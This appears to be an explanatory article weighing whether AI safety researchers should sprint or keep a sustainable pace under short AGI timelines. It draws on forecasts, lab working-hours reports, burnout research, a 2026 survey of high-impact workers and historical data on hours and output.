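# Sprint or sustainable pace: how hard AI safety researchers should work if timelines are short

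## AI safety work, AI timelines and the hours people keep

AI safety work is research, engineering, testing, policy and advocacy meant to reduce severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Many people who do it think artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do, may be only a few years away. They disagree about how hard to work until then. Some work evenings and weekends for months. Others keep hours they could sustain for a decade, partly because they fear burnout, the lasting exhaustion that chronic stress at work can cause.

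In this debate, a sustainable pace is the most a person can work for years without their health or output declining, and a sprint is a period of work above that level. Sixty hours a week may be a sprint for one researcher and sustainable for another, so an hour count alone does not show which one someone is doing.

### Who does the work

AI companies have their own safety teams, which study how models behave, train them to behave better and test them before release. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, co-founder Sam McCandlish leads much of this work, according to a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute test models from several companies and advise officials.

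Nonprofits do similar testing from outside, and some write policy proposals or campaign. One of the best-known nonprofits is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which is based in Berkeley, California, and funded by donations. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes three lines of work: measuring abilities that could lead to a loss of human control over AI, measuring how well automated monitors catch bad behaviour, and assessing risk for companies and governments. Fellows, who are often early in their careers, do research for a few months on a grant or stipend and hope it leads to a job.

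Deadlines differ across these settings. A company team that tests a new model has to finish before the model ships, and a fellow must have something to show when the grant runs out. Someone studying a basic question about how neural networks learn may have no outside deadline except the arrival of AGI, and nobody knows when that will be.

### What a timeline is

A timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive. In conversation, people usually give only the median, the date by which they think there is a 50% chance that it will have arrived. The remaining probability can extend far past that date, and the median doesn't show how it is spread.

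A researcher might give a 50% chance to each of two views of AI progress. In any three-year stretch, if AGI has not already arrived, the chance that it arrives is 75% on the fast view and 25% on the slow one. These average to 50% for the first three years, so the researcher's median is three years. The chance that AGI has still not arrived after ten years is about 1% on the fast view and 38% on the slow one, which averages to roughly 20%. A researcher can therefore sincerely say "three years" and still see about a one in five chance of having more than ten.

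Doubt about the rate of progress thickens the tail. A researcher with the same median who was certain of a single constant rate would expect half the probability to remain after three years, a quarter after six, an eighth after nine and about 10% after ten.

Published forecasts also combine a short median with a substantial chance of a much longer wait. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead estimated when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for code. In August 2026 he put the chance at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. His median was therefore less than three and a half years away, but he left a 20% chance that the wait would exceed eight years. His group's computer model had produced 70% and nearly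 90%, and he lowered both because he thought such high confidence was unwarranted.

### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

Forecasters differ over dates and also over what they are dating, so the milestone has to travel with the number.

The longest timelines here come from a large panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If this happens, the median expert's date for it was 2050,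 with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047.

People often quote the 2050 figure without its condition. Multiplying by the condition's 80% probability gives, very roughly, a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median is later than 2050. However, the system itself could come earlier than the date in the question, because a majority of a panel may take a while to agree that AGI exists. Forecasters of this kind have also lately expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, with AI experts somewhat closer. The panel also answered in April and May, before the year's most striking evidence came out.

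That evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which measures how fast Anthropic's models were improving and gives no date for AGI. METR's staff spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that the speed-up was 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of test scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's researchers attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, which Anthropic's staff use mainly as an assistant.

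If the doubled rate held, and if the remaining work toward AGI consisted of such tasks, someone who had expected AGI in six years would have to expect it in three. Both conditions are open to doubt. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) listed METR's own reservations, which were that the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and so may exaggerate the gain, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But further automation of research could also speed up progress again. Outsiders cannot judge well between these possibilities because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

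The AI Futures Project, whose members have some of the shortest timelines in the field, reacted within five days. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The simple extrapolations behind them put the superhuman researcher's arrival between July 2027 and mid-2028, and a fuller model put it in February 2027. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published quickly and that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought errors very unlikely to overturn the main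 conclusion.

The group expects much faster progress than the panel does. It gives at least a 35% chance that its white-collar milestone, AI better than top experts at virtually everything, will be reached before 2028. The panel's figures imply about a 20% chance of reaching a lower bar, the 90th-percentile professional, by 2039. Some of the gap comes from the group's assumption of no slowdown, and some from the panel's earlier survey date. Most of the rest is probably a real disagreement about whether AI that improves AI research will set off a runaway acceleration.

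Two researchers argued over that point in late November. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind how likely they thought an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert was before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and Erdil put it at around 20%. Erdil doubts that better software alone, running on a fixed stock of chips, can keep speeding up its own improvement for long. His median for full automation is 2040, 14 years away, yet he still sees about a one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion within little more than two years.

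### The hours people report

Accounts of very long hours in AI come mostly from the companies that build the models. In August 2026 the BBC published interviews with current and former employees of several of these companies, summarised in TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs harder, not easier* (2026). A former technical employee of OpenAI worked at least 70 hours most weeks before leaving in 2025, and recalled regular crisis meetings and weekends spent catching up or checking that nothing had broken. That person now works 50 to 60 hours a week at an AI startup, except during the intense periods before a release. Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic described major pushes of more than 90 hours a week that last for weeks. Neither company responded to the BBC.

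Earlier reports gave similar figures. Orosz (2025) wrote in *The Pulse #142* that weeks of 80 hours or more were becoming the norm across AI startups. Two months later, *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (Olson and Bobrowsky, 2025) reported weeks of 80 to 100 hours among top researchers and executives at the biggest laboratories, several of whom compared their situation to war. Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, described the aim as packing 20 years of scientific progress into two, a remark that PYMNTS repeated in *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*.

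Some startups work a schedule called "996", which means 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, or 72 hours including meals. It was already common in China and has begun to appear among technology firms in San Francisco, according to VietTimes, which drew on a podcast with the AI researchers Nathan Lambert and Sebastian Raschka. Raschka thought that Silicon Valley's version was less intense than China's but moving towards it. Lambert named OpenAI and Anthropic as leading examples of the culture, and said that people there accept it because they want to do the work, but that nobody can keep it up forever.

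People closer to AI safety report a much wider range of hours. Many AI safety workers come from the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, and its members have compared their hours online. A software engineer retraining in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend) counted about 20 productive hours a week. Another person was at work for about 45 hours a week and focused for 25 to 35 of them. Someone who wanted above all to prevent human extinction reported the most, working 12 hours a day, seven days a week.

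### Why the figures mislead

That last week comes to 84 hours, but the person who reported it counted between 50 and 60 of them as productive work. About 15 hours went on things like social media and tasks that were not on the day's list, and another 10 to 15 went on calls. Someone else in the same discussion claimed 75 hours and gave a schedule of 8.30 a.m. to 10.30 p.m. on weekdays, with three hours off each day, and about eight hours over the weekend. That adds up to 63 hours, or 71 if the eight hours were for each weekend day.

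People often overstate their hours slightly because they forget late starts, long lunches and the half hour lost to something else, and they tend to describe the week they intended to have. A manager who had gone through the schedules of 10 to 15 people found that, over months, almost none of them worked as much as they believed. The manager offered to bet that a careful count of one person's reported 75-hour week would come out at least 20% lower. That person replied that they had already corrected the figure, because their first attempt at time tracking had come out about 35% below what they would otherwise have quoted. Nobody knows how much to discount the hours reported at the laboratories, but a 90-hour week would still be long at 72 hours after a 20% discount, or at 58 or 59 after a 35% discount.

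Selection also affects which working hours get reported. Reporters look for people with a striking story, and people who go home at six seldom have one. Others keep quiet out of shame. One participant in the online discussion admitted to doubts about whether they worked enough, then worried that a future employer might read the comment and see a slacker.

Self-reports of productivity have the same problem. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae, METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because employees had answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company proportionally.

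None of the company accounts singles out safety staff. TechSpot doesn't identify anyone it quotes as a member of a safety team, and the pressures its sources describe, such as product deadlines, broken systems and harsh performance reviews, apply to model development in general. Safety staff at the same companies probably feel some of this pressure, especially those who test models before a release. The figures are a poor guide to the hours of government testers or nonprofit researchers. The AI Futures Project gives one small example of a sprint outside the companies. It published its August forecast late, partly because of a "crunch" to publish another report.

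### What AI tools do to the workload

A study from the University of California, Berkeley, suggests that workers may fill the time AI saves them with more work instead of working shorter weeks. Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student, spent eight months observing a US technology company of about 200 people where staff had broad access to AI tools, and carried out more than 40 interviews. Willison (2026), a programmer who recognised the effect from his own work, dates the study to April through December 2025. Ye and Aruna Ranganathan published early findings in the *Harvard Business Review* as *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*.

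In an interview with Counts, a writer at Berkeley's business school, Ye explained how the extra work came about. Employees took on tasks that a colleague would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts to the AI at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, filling the natural pauses in the day. They also kept several jobs going at once, with AI agents running in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting. Often no manager had asked for this. Expectations then rose to match the new output, and the extra effort became standard.

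The study covers one company, and Ye had no similar firm without AI tools to compare it with. The published findings also don't report hours, so we can't tell how much longer anyone worked. Still, the mechanism should apply fairly well to AI safety, where researchers use the same tools on open-ended problems and always have another experiment to run. Ye also noticed that people spoke of momentum when they described a single moment of work with AI, but of feeling busy and stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole. A researcher who judges a pace by how one afternoon felt may therefore misjudge how long they can keep it up.

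### Three positions

People who do AI safety work tend towards one of three views on how hard to work when timelines are short but uncertain. Some would sprint now, because AGI may arrive before overwork wears them down. Others would keep a steady pace, because the work may go on for ten years or more and a person who burns out early contributes less over that time. A third group would save their energy to sprint in the last months before AGI, when they expect an hour of work to matter most.

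## What burnout is and how common it is in AI safety

Most researchers define burnout as a combination of exhaustion, cynicism about the work and a declining sense of competence. Christina Maslach, a social psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, defined it this way in the early 1980s. She and Susan Jackson wrote a questionnaire, the Maslach Burnout Inventory, to measure all three. By 2015, 88% of scientific publications on burnout used it, according to *The Hungarian adaptation of the work-related Burnout Assessment Tool (BAT)*.

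The first version was for people who work closely with those they serve, such as teachers and healthcare workers, and its items on cynicism were about the people served. In a later general version, those items are about the work itself. This suits AI safety better, since many researchers seldom meet the people their work is supposed to protect.

The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted nearly the same three-part description in ICD-11, the edition of its International Classification of Diseases that took effect in 2022. WHO attributes burnout to chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed. It classifies burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition, and applies the term only to work. That last restriction is awkward in AI safety, because a researcher who lies awake over what AI may do to their children is worrying about both their job and their private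 life.

### Tiredness, depression and anxiety

The exhaustion of burnout persists after ordinary rest and tends to come with detachment or a sense of failure. A researcher who is only tired recovers after some sleep or a few days off, and usually still cares about the work.

Burnout centres on the job, at least early on, while depression affects the whole of life. A depressed person often loses pleasure in friends, food and hobbies as well as work, and may feel worthless or think about suicide. Anxiety is fear of something that may happen, and an anxious person can have plenty of energy and do good work.

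Burnout overlaps with depression and anxiety. Koutsimani, Montgomery and Georganta (2019), in *The Relationship Between Burnout, Depression, and Anxiety*, pooled earlier studies and found a correlation of 0.52 between burnout and depression and 0.46 between burnout and anxiety. Differences in burnout therefore account, statistically, for about 27% of the differences in depression. Two measures of the same condition would normally agree more closely, although some psychologists argue that burnout is a form of depression. The distinction matters to anyone deciding whether to cut their hours, because depression often needs treatment, and someone who mistakes it for overwork may rest for months without getting better.

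### How the inventory turns answers into scores

People who take the general version rate 16 statements by how often they apply, from 0 for "never" to 6 for "every day". Five statements concern exhaustion, five concern cynicism and six concern effectiveness at work. Averaging the answers within each group gives three scores. According to *Burnout Among Nursing Home Care Aides and the Effects on Resident Outcomes*, researchers should report the scores separately because they do not necessarily rise and fall together. An AI safety worker may be exhausted every day and still feel effective, or sleep well but no longer believe in the project.

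To say what share of a group has burnout, researchers must also choose a cutoff for what counts as a case, and they choose different ones. In *Burnout among school teachers*, a Swedish follow-up study, teachers counted as high on exhaustion only if they had at least three of the five symptoms once a week or more. *Burnout among Swedish school teachers* uses the same weekly threshold, on the grounds that the steps of the scale are uneven and weekly symptoms mark a real shift from monthly ones.

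The student version of the inventory has no official threshold. In *Behaviour-based functional and dysfunctional strategies of medical students to cope with burnout*, students counted as having burnout if they had either high exhaustion or high cynicism, and high exhaustion meant scoring at least 16 out of 30 on the five exhaustion items. A student who scored 3 on four of those items and 4 on the fifth would therefore count as a case. On the Swedish scale, the same answers mean four symptoms a few times a month and one weekly, which is not enough even for high exhaustion.

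The measured rate of burnout can depend heavily on how researchers define it. *Prevalence of Burnout Among Physicians* (Rotenstein et al., 2018) reviewed 182 studies and counted at least 142 different definitions of burnout or its parts. Rates of overall burnout in those studies ranged from 0% to 80.5%.

A single yes-or-no question about burnout tends to give a higher rate than a strict use of the inventory. People decide for themselves what burnout means, and some will say yes because of a bad month. Mild cases count because there is no minimum frequency, and people can say yes if they are exhausted but not cynical or ineffective. Unless the question names a period, they may also count episodes that ended years ago. If one worker in ten, chosen at random, has a six-month episode each year, about 57% will have had at least one after eight years, but only about 5% will be in one on any given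 day.

### Long hours or missing rewards

People explain burnout in two main ways. One is long hours, which use up energy faster than evenings and weekends restore it. The other is effort that no longer brings results, recognition or progress. The two explanations lead to different advice about sprinting. If long hours are the main cause, anyone who sprints for long enough will burn out. If unrewarded effort is the main cause, one researcher might get through a year of 60-hour weeks on a project that is going well, while another burns out at 40 hours a week on one that has stalled.

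The job demands-resources model, which Evangelia Demerouti, Arnold Bakker and colleagues proposed in 2001, explains burnout in terms of a job's demands and resources. Demands are the parts of a job that take sustained effort, such as a heavy workload or tight deadlines. Resources are the parts that help people meet those demands or make the effort worthwhile, such as control over their work, support from colleagues, useful feedback and job security. In the model, high demands lead mainly to exhaustion, and scarce resources lead mainly to detachment. Plentiful resources also make high demands easier to bear.

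Studies that follow workers over time broadly support this picture. *A systematic review including meta-analysis of work environment and burnout symptoms* (Aronsson et al., 2017) assessed 25 studies that measured working conditions first and burnout symptoms one to five years later. People with high demands, heavy workloads, low rewards or insecure jobs were more likely to become exhausted. The evidence was strongest that control over one's work protected people from exhaustion and that poor support at work made it more likely. A loss of the sense of achievement followed only from low reward. So long hours explain part of burnout, mostly the exhaustion, and low reward is needed to explain the rest.

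Burnout can also make a job harder. *Reciprocal effects between job stressors and burnout* (Guthier, Dormann and Voelkle, 2020) pooled 48 studies that followed a total of 26,319 people. Stress at work predicted later burnout, but the effect was small, and burnout predicted later stress at work more strongly. An exhausted person gets less done, falls behind and finds the same workload heavier. A survey taken at one moment will therefore exaggerate how much of the burnout came from the workload. The finding is also a reason to ease off early, before stress and burnout start to worsen each other.

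None of these studies followed AI safety workers, and most measured workload or pressure rather than hours. The general pattern probably carries over, because it appears in many occupations, but demands and resources vary within the field. Researchers who choose their own questions and hours have much of the control that seems to protect people from burnout, but they get little feedback on what matters most, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that their work prevented. Government testers who work to a company's release date have less control, but they do get to finish pieces of work.

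### The 2026 survey of people in high-impact work

The best-known figures on burnout in AI safety come from a 2026 survey by Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement organisation ClearerThinking.org, and his team. They surveyed people who work on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), AI, animal welfare and similar causes. Rodriguez interviewed Greenberg about the results in June for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do a lot of good. Rodriguez's summary puts the sample at about 80. Greenberg said 60 to 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

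Respondents ticked the psychological challenges they faced from a list, and the median person ticked six. The most common was difficulty switching off from work, at 68%. Impostor syndrome, a secret fear of not being good enough for one's position, followed at 60%, then burnout at 59%, guilt at 56% and anxiety or worry at 54%. Fewer ticked loneliness or isolation (32%), hopelessness or depression (29%), difficulties with other people (28%) and fear of death (22%). Of all respondents, 52% said that their difficulties at least moderately hurt their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

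However, very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety disorder or major depression. According to Greenberg, this is because people can struggle a good deal without fitting the pattern of either condition. Some respondents said their anxiety had gone down once they started working on the problem, and a couple complained that the mental health question had no option for saying the work had improved their mental health.

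Greenberg described the 59% as having "some experience with burnout", and noted that the word could mean a loss of motivation to one person and being too stressed to function to another. The figure is therefore not a rate of burnout in Maslach's sense. We can't tell from the answers how many respondents were exhausted at the time, or how many were also cynical and ineffective. The 52% may be a better measure of lost work, since respondents were judging a consequence rather than applying a label. But it is still their own estimate, and it covers everything on the list, including guilt and loneliness, as well as burnout.

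With 80 respondents, chance alone could move the 59% by about 11 percentage points either way. Self-selection could move it further. If people who had experienced burnout were twice as likely to answer a survey about psychological difficulties, a true rate of 42% would show up as 59%. The survey could also have undercounted burnout, because people who had left the field over it would have been hard to reach, and some who were still in the field may have been too tired to reply. Greenberg did not report separate results for AI safety, so nobody outside his team can tell whether burnout was more or less common there than among people working on animal welfare.

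There was also no control group. Asking the same questions of similar people in other demanding jobs would help show whether the work itself does harm.

### Alarming subject or insecure careers

In a 2026 online discussion among effective altruists, one participant tried to supply that comparison by asking an AI model to find similar figures for early-career academics, who also tend to be ambitious and to compete for status in jobs with weak boundaries. The table shows the main figures alongside the survey's.

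| Difficulty | Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% | 78% of PhD students ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Impostor syndrome | 60% | 42% of PhD students often had impostor thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% | 17% or 39% had clinical-level symptoms, depending on the study |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% or 27% had clinical-level symptoms of depression, depending on the study |
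| Loneliness | 32% | 24% of doctoral researchers were severely or very severely lonely |
| Leaving | 45% had considered leaving or cutting back | 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns |

The lower figures for anxiety and depression match those in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation among Ph.D. students* (Satinsky et al., 2021), which pooled 16 studies of 23,469 students for depression and nine studies of 15,626 students for anxiety. The AI model had cited the nine anxiety studies for both results, but this error does not change the percentages. Other rows rely on less evidence. The impostor figure comes from 302 students in Australia, and the loneliness figure from 222 doctoral researchers in the Berlin area during the COVID-19 pandemic.

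Hardly any row compares the same measure in both groups. Ranking work–life balance as a concern is different from being unable to switch off, and ticking "anxiety or worry" on a list is much easier than reaching a clinical threshold. The closest match is on clinical symptoms, where the AI safety group may be doing better. Greenberg's team found very few people with a likely disorder, whereas about a quarter of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms of depression. Greenberg gave no percentage, so the size of any gap is unknown.

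The participant who gathered the figures concluded that burnout in AI safety may simply come from the long hours, perfectionism and uncertain careers familiar from other workplaces. On this view, people in the field have a motive to blame the importance of their work instead, because that explanation is flattering. If the cause is ordinary, the field can borrow remedies that other institutions have already tried.

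Another participant drew the opposite conclusion from the same table. Academics suffer from low pay, little job security and too many PhDs for the available posts. The participant argued that AI safety has more money and fewer of these problems, yet its workers report similar or worse distress. Something else must therefore be adding to their distress, most likely having to think about a possible catastrophe every day.

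Therapists who treat people working on existential risks have described how burnout could develop. Rodriguez told Greenberg that, by their account, clients often feel a kind of high when they first discover the problem. Some later slip into a constant, low-grade state of emergency, checking the news compulsively and feeling unable to stop working. Therapists see the people who are struggling, so their accounts show that this happens but not how often.

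The second participant's argument depends on AI safety jobs being secure, and someone replying in the same discussion doubted that they are. Organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety had only about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, by one estimate that is probably too low. Training programme organisers expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026, many of them part-time or only a few months long. In a dataset of 647 people who had completed one of nine fellowships, 21.5% had done another such fellowship at some point.

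Competition for places is also severe. MATS, a large research fellowship for people entering the field, accepted about 15% of applicants in 2024 and has more recently accepted 4–7%. Roughly three-quarters of its fellows continue into an extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS has followed only one group after an extension, and it had just 18 people. Five months later, 17% of them were unemployed and another 33% were doing independent research. Some AI safety fellows have to win their next position every few months, whereas postdoctoral researchers usually have funding for a year or more. Several AI safety programmes do pay well, however.

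This reply removes the main support for the claim that the subject matter must be responsible. It doesn't show that insecure careers are responsible either, because the survey didn't separate people with permanent jobs from people on grants. Another participant pointed out a third possibility, that believing AI safety is urgent and neglected brings people into the field and makes them work hard, but also makes them anxious. In that case, an employer couldn't remove the cause of the stress without losing some of the motivation.

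A better test would compare people who have the same employer and type of contract but do different work, such as safety staff and product engineers at the same AI company. If the safety staff were more distressed at the same hours, the subject matter would be a more convincing explanation. Job insecurity would be more convincing if short-term fellows in AI safety and in biology were similarly distressed. Until someone makes these comparisons, insecure jobs and heavy demands are a slightly better explanation, because studies of other occupations already link them to exhaustion.

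### The AI Security Institute

The most direct report of stress among AI safety staff appeared in the *Financial Times* on 22 September 2026. It said that several employees of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had taken leave or had counselling because of psychological difficulties. The newspaper's information came from four people familiar with the matter, according to the South Korean account by 이 (2026), *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사*. They blamed intense rounds of testing before each model release and the speed at which models were spreading and improving.

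Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a Russian summary of the same report, adds that morale at the institute had fallen. A former employee told the *Financial Times* that believing you work on the world's most important problem can produce a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture and management style. The subject matter could therefore do harm even if nobody is afraid of AI, because managers who think the stakes are enormous may ask for more than they otherwise would, and staff who agree may find it hard to refuse.

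The case fits both sides of the dispute over causes. Tight schedules set by outsiders are a standard example of high demands and low control, and they would wear down testers of any product. Fear of the models is particular to this work. Short-term funding does not come up in these accounts, so insecure careers cannot be the only source of stress in the field. "Several" employees is hard to interpret without knowing how many people work there and how many would take stress leave in an ordinary government office.

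Automated tests do part of the work at a testing body, but experienced people have to recognise dangerous behaviour that the tests miss. Kommersant notes that when these people are on long sick leave, less independent testing gets done just when new models need it.

### Lilian Weng's departure from Thinking Machines Lab

Lilian Weng, who once led safety research at OpenAI and later co-founded the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, announced on 28 July 2026 that she was stepping down from the company. She wrote in a note to colleagues that stress and workload had pushed her "beyond what my health can sustain physically". She had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life, but did not name a diagnosis. *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed her return on 29 July. Her new job is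 on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

Weng left one AI company for health reasons and joined another within two days, which some readers saw as a contradiction. She had said that being a co-founder was taking a toll and that she wanted a more focused position, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Her explanation fits the demands-resources model, in which the makeup of a job matters as well as its hours. She was evidently overloaded and unwell, but that is not enough to call it burnout in Maslach's sense. Nothing in her statement suggests cynicism about AI research or doubts about her ability, and her quick return suggests that she still wanted to do the work. Neither job was a safety role, so her case shows how demanding an AI startup can be for a founder but is weak evidence about AI safety researchers.

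Other AI executives who stepped back had specific illnesses. IT之家's *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article, describes two. Fidji Simo of OpenAI, who has a chronic condition that causes palpitations and fainting, took medical leave and later became a part-time adviser. Greg Yang, a co-founder of xAI, moved to an informal advisory role after a diagnosis of Lyme disease, and said he sometimes slept 12 hours a day without recovering. Long hours may have made these conditions harder to live with, but they should not be counted as burnout.

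### What helps

The best evidence on reducing burnout comes from medicine. *Controlled Interventions to Reduce Burnout in Physicians* (Panagioti et al., 2017) pooled 20 comparisons involving 1,550 physicians. Programmes for individuals, such as training in mindfulness or coping skills, reduced burnout by 0.18 standard deviations relative to a control group, which means the average participant did better than about 57% of the control group. Changes to the organisation, such as different schedules or a lighter workload, reduced it by 0.45 standard deviations, which means the average participant did better than about 67%.

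Both effects are fairly small, and hospital rotas differ from research. Still, the ranking is consistent with the evidence on causes, since a breathing exercise doesn't change the workload or the lack of control. An employer such as the AI Security Institute could hire more testers, rotate people off urgent evaluations or press companies for earlier access to their models. A fellow on a three-month grant has no employer to make such changes. The nearest equivalent is a longer grant, which only a funder can provide.

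Most of the help available to AI safety workers today is aimed at individuals. Rethink Wellbeing, a nonprofit that serves effective altruists, runs peer-led groups based on cognitive behavioural therapy, in which people learn to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. The programme is free to participants because a grant funds it. Rethink Wellbeing's operations lead wrote in 2026 that results from earlier groups suggested a potential gain of 4 to 8 productive hours a week.

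That would be a remarkable result, equal to 10–20% of a 40-hour week. The operations lead did not say how the hours were counted or whether there was a control group. The participants were ambitious altruists, not specifically AI safety workers. If the figure compares their own estimates before and after the programme, some of the gain would have appeared anyway, because people tend to sign up for help when they are at their worst, and many then improve without it. Participants who have put weeks into a programme may also want to believe it worked, and people's estimates of their own productive hours are unreliable.

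Another figure from the same online discussion provides a rough check. One participant asked the AI model Claude Fable 5 how much work the field loses to mental health difficulties. It estimated 6–7% of total output, with an 80% chance that the loss was between 3% and 13%. The participant had only skimmed the model's reasoning and suspected that the real loss was larger. Taken at face value, the midpoint of 6.5% is 2.6 hours of a 40-hour week. If the whole loss fell on the 52% of workers who say that their difficulties at least moderately hurt their effectiveness, each would lose about five hours a week. To give back 4 to 8 hours, a programme would have to recover most of that loss at the low end of the range and more than all of it at the high end. This could happen for people who were struggling badly when they joined, but it is unlikely for typical AI safety workers.

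Rethink Wellbeing could settle the matter with an inexpensive trial in which half of its applicants start at once and the other half start three months later. Before the second group starts, it could compare the two groups' time logs and scores on the Maslach Burnout Inventory.

Greenberg recommends that people with the constant alertness the therapists described choose a few trusted sources of AI news and ignore the rest. He thinks that people who keep checking the news rarely discover a new danger and mostly remind themselves of the old ones. He compares them to a friend who is afraid of flying and boards a plane only after studying the forecast. After each safe flight, the friend concludes that checking the weather kept them safe, so the fear never fades. The advice is free to follow and has a plausible basis in how anxiety works, but his survey did not test it.

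Getting people to use help may be harder than providing it. One directory for effective altruists lists 80 therapists, coaches and similar providers. Yet a professional coach who had worked in the community for nearly five years had received only about a dozen inquiries from its members, not counting those at conferences, and had taken on fewer than half of them. Someone looking for a therapist found the directories not very useful and wanted a vetted list of clinicians who already understood AI safety. Such clinicians would at least avoid relying on a standard exercise for anxiety, in which clients weigh the evidence for and against a fear. Greenberg warns that it is of little use to clients who have already done so at length and concluded that the danger is real.

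## What longer hours produce

Someone who moves from 40 hours a week to 60 accepts a higher risk of burnout to get more done. How much more depends on marginal output, which is what one more hour adds to total output for the week. Average output is total output divided by the hours worked.

Longer hours can lower marginal and average output while total output still rises. In an invented example, a researcher produces one unit of work an hour for the first 40 hours of the week, half a unit an hour for the next 10 and a quarter of a unit an hour for the last 10. The total is 40 + 5 + 2.5 = 47.5 units, so 50% more hours give 19% more output. Marginal output has fallen by three-quarters and average output has fallen from 1 unit an hour to 0.79, but total output is still rising at hour 60. It would fall only if an extra hour did more harm than good, for instance because a tired researcher introduced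 a bug that took a morning to find.

Shorter hours can raise output per hour while lowering total output, and people who confuse the two tend to conclude that short hours produce more. In 1920 the physiologist H. M. Vernon reported that cutting factory shifts from eight hours to four raised output per hour by 11.5%. Lynette Bye, a productivity coach for effective altruists, tracked down the result for a review of research on working hours. Working half the time at an 11.5% higher rate produces only 56% as much, so each worker's daily output must have fallen by 44%. The factory could make up the difference by running more shifts with more people, but a team can't do that when only one person understands a particular experiment.

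### Munitions workers in 1916

The best data on long hours and total output are more than a century old. When the First World War began, the British government suspended its limits on hours in munitions factories, and weeks of 70 to 90 hours became common for men. A government committee on the workers' health commissioned investigators to study how hours affected output. Pencavel (2014) reanalysed their records in *The Productivity of Working Hours*.

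His main data set covers four groups at one factory in the English Midlands, about 210 women, men and youths who machined parts for shells. It has 122 observations, each giving one group's average hours and output for one week, and the hours range from 24 to 72.5. Most of the workers were paid by the piece, so the factory kept good records of their output. The workers did not know that anyone would study those records.

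Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week. Beyond that, extra hours added less and less, but total output kept rising until about 63 hours before falling. Other ways of fitting the curve put the peak between 64 and 68 hours. A 70-hour week produced about as much as a 56-hour week.

When workers pass 48 hours, marginal and average output start to fall, but total output does not start to fall there. Secondary accounts often get this wrong. Luxton, in the World Economic Forum article *Does working fewer hours make you more productive?*, wrote that output started to fall once workers passed 48 hours. A rough calculation from Pencavel's estimates suggests that a worker who went from 40 hours to 60 produced between 27% and 38% more in total, well above the 19% in the illustrative example.

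The exact peak is uncertain because three-quarters of the weeks were 56 hours or shorter. Pencavel concludes more cautiously that output hardly changes with additional hours above 60. In weeks of 49 hours or more, working 10% more hours was associated with only 1.7% more output, an estimate barely distinguishable from zero.

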